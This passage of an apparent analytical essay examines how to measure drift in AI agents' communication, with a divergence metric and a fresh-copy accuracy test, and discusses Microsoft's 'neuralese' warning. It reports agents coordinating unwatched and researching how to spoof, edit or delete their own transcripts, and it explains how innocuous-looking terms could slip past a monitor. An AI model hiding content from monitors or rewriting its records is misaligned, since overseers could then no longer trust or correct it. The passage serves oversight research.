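$$JSD(P,Q)=H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(P)+H(Q)}{2}$$

$H$ is entropy, and the result is zero if each word is equally common in both forums. The average over all 861 pairs of forums rose from 0.39 to 0.52 between the fifth week and the twenty-second, and 816 of the pairs moved apart. The forums' vocabularies could separate without any agent changing how it wrote, because newcomers tended to join forums whose style they already matched, and agents that fitted in stayed active longer. Agents that stayed for a long time didn't become more alike in their language, so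 the rise doesn't show that agents were developing dialects.

Word counts also can't detect a change in a word's meaning if its frequency stays the same. If two populations each use "red" in 1 per cent of their messages, but for different objects, the word adds nothing to the divergence. A measure of how predictable the text is would flag "@D8fB", which anyone can see is strange, but miss "clean null", which a monitor would need more help to catch.

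The fixed Facebook bot suggests a better measure. An analyst could give each message to a fresh copy of the receiving model, which has read none of the earlier conversation, and compare how often the fresh copy and the real receiver respond correctly:

$$\text{drift}=\text{accuracy of receiver}-\text{accuracy of fresh copy}$$

In the guessing game, a fresh copy that sees "red" and six featureless objects can only guess, so it will be right about 17 per cent of the time. If the real receiver were right 70 per cent of the time, the gap would be 53 points. Honest references to earlier messages, such as "the same one as before", could account for some of the gap, so the analyst would have to supply that context or leave those messages out. The gap also depends on which question the analyst asks. A fresh copy would correctly answer that CLEAN_NULL means no effect, so the gap would appear only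 if somebody asked how thorough the test had been.

No comparable test exists for the vectors that two cars trained together exchange, because no fresh reader has ever known the code. The strongest reason to prefer text seems to be that people can check how far its readability has decayed, and can restart the agents or step in when it has decayed too far. Schmidt Sciences adds that a person can take over from an agent when people can follow the team's messages. But text can also carry hidden content, so the agents may have exchanged more than people can read, even if the transcript shows no measurable drift.

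### Microsoft's warning

On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in *AI safety can't wait* that agents had begun to communicate in neuralese, a language that people can't understand. Scribner (2026), in *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands*, notes that Smith didn't say which agents do this or how widespread it is. Smith also wrote that leading laboratories are developing models that increasingly reason internally. That concerns the newer sense of "neuralese", and a model that reasons without text can still send its messages in English.

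Scribner cites Zou and colleagues' results for LatentMAS, a research system designed to pass caches, as an example of wordless communication. The results show that agents can communicate this way, but not that agents in commercial use have started to.

Smith's post accompanied a longer Microsoft report, *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026). According to Baronchelli, the report uses "neuralese" for any AI reasoning or communication that people can't see or can't understand, and lists the Hugging Face intrusion as one example. The agents on that message board wrote in text, with shorthand that investigators could largely work out. The case is good evidence that agents will coordinate where nobody is watching and coin terms as they do so, but not that they have moved to vectors.

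The incident better supports another of the report's demands, for independent evidence of what agents do. Some of the agents had researched how to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts, and a readable transcript is no use as evidence if the agent has rewritten it.

Microsoft has also drafted a code of conduct that prohibits its models from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. The code would rule out LatentMAS caches and, under the report's broad definition, probably "@D8fB". It would allow a result that reads CLEAN_NULL, because readers would recognise the words even if they had never checked what the tool tests.
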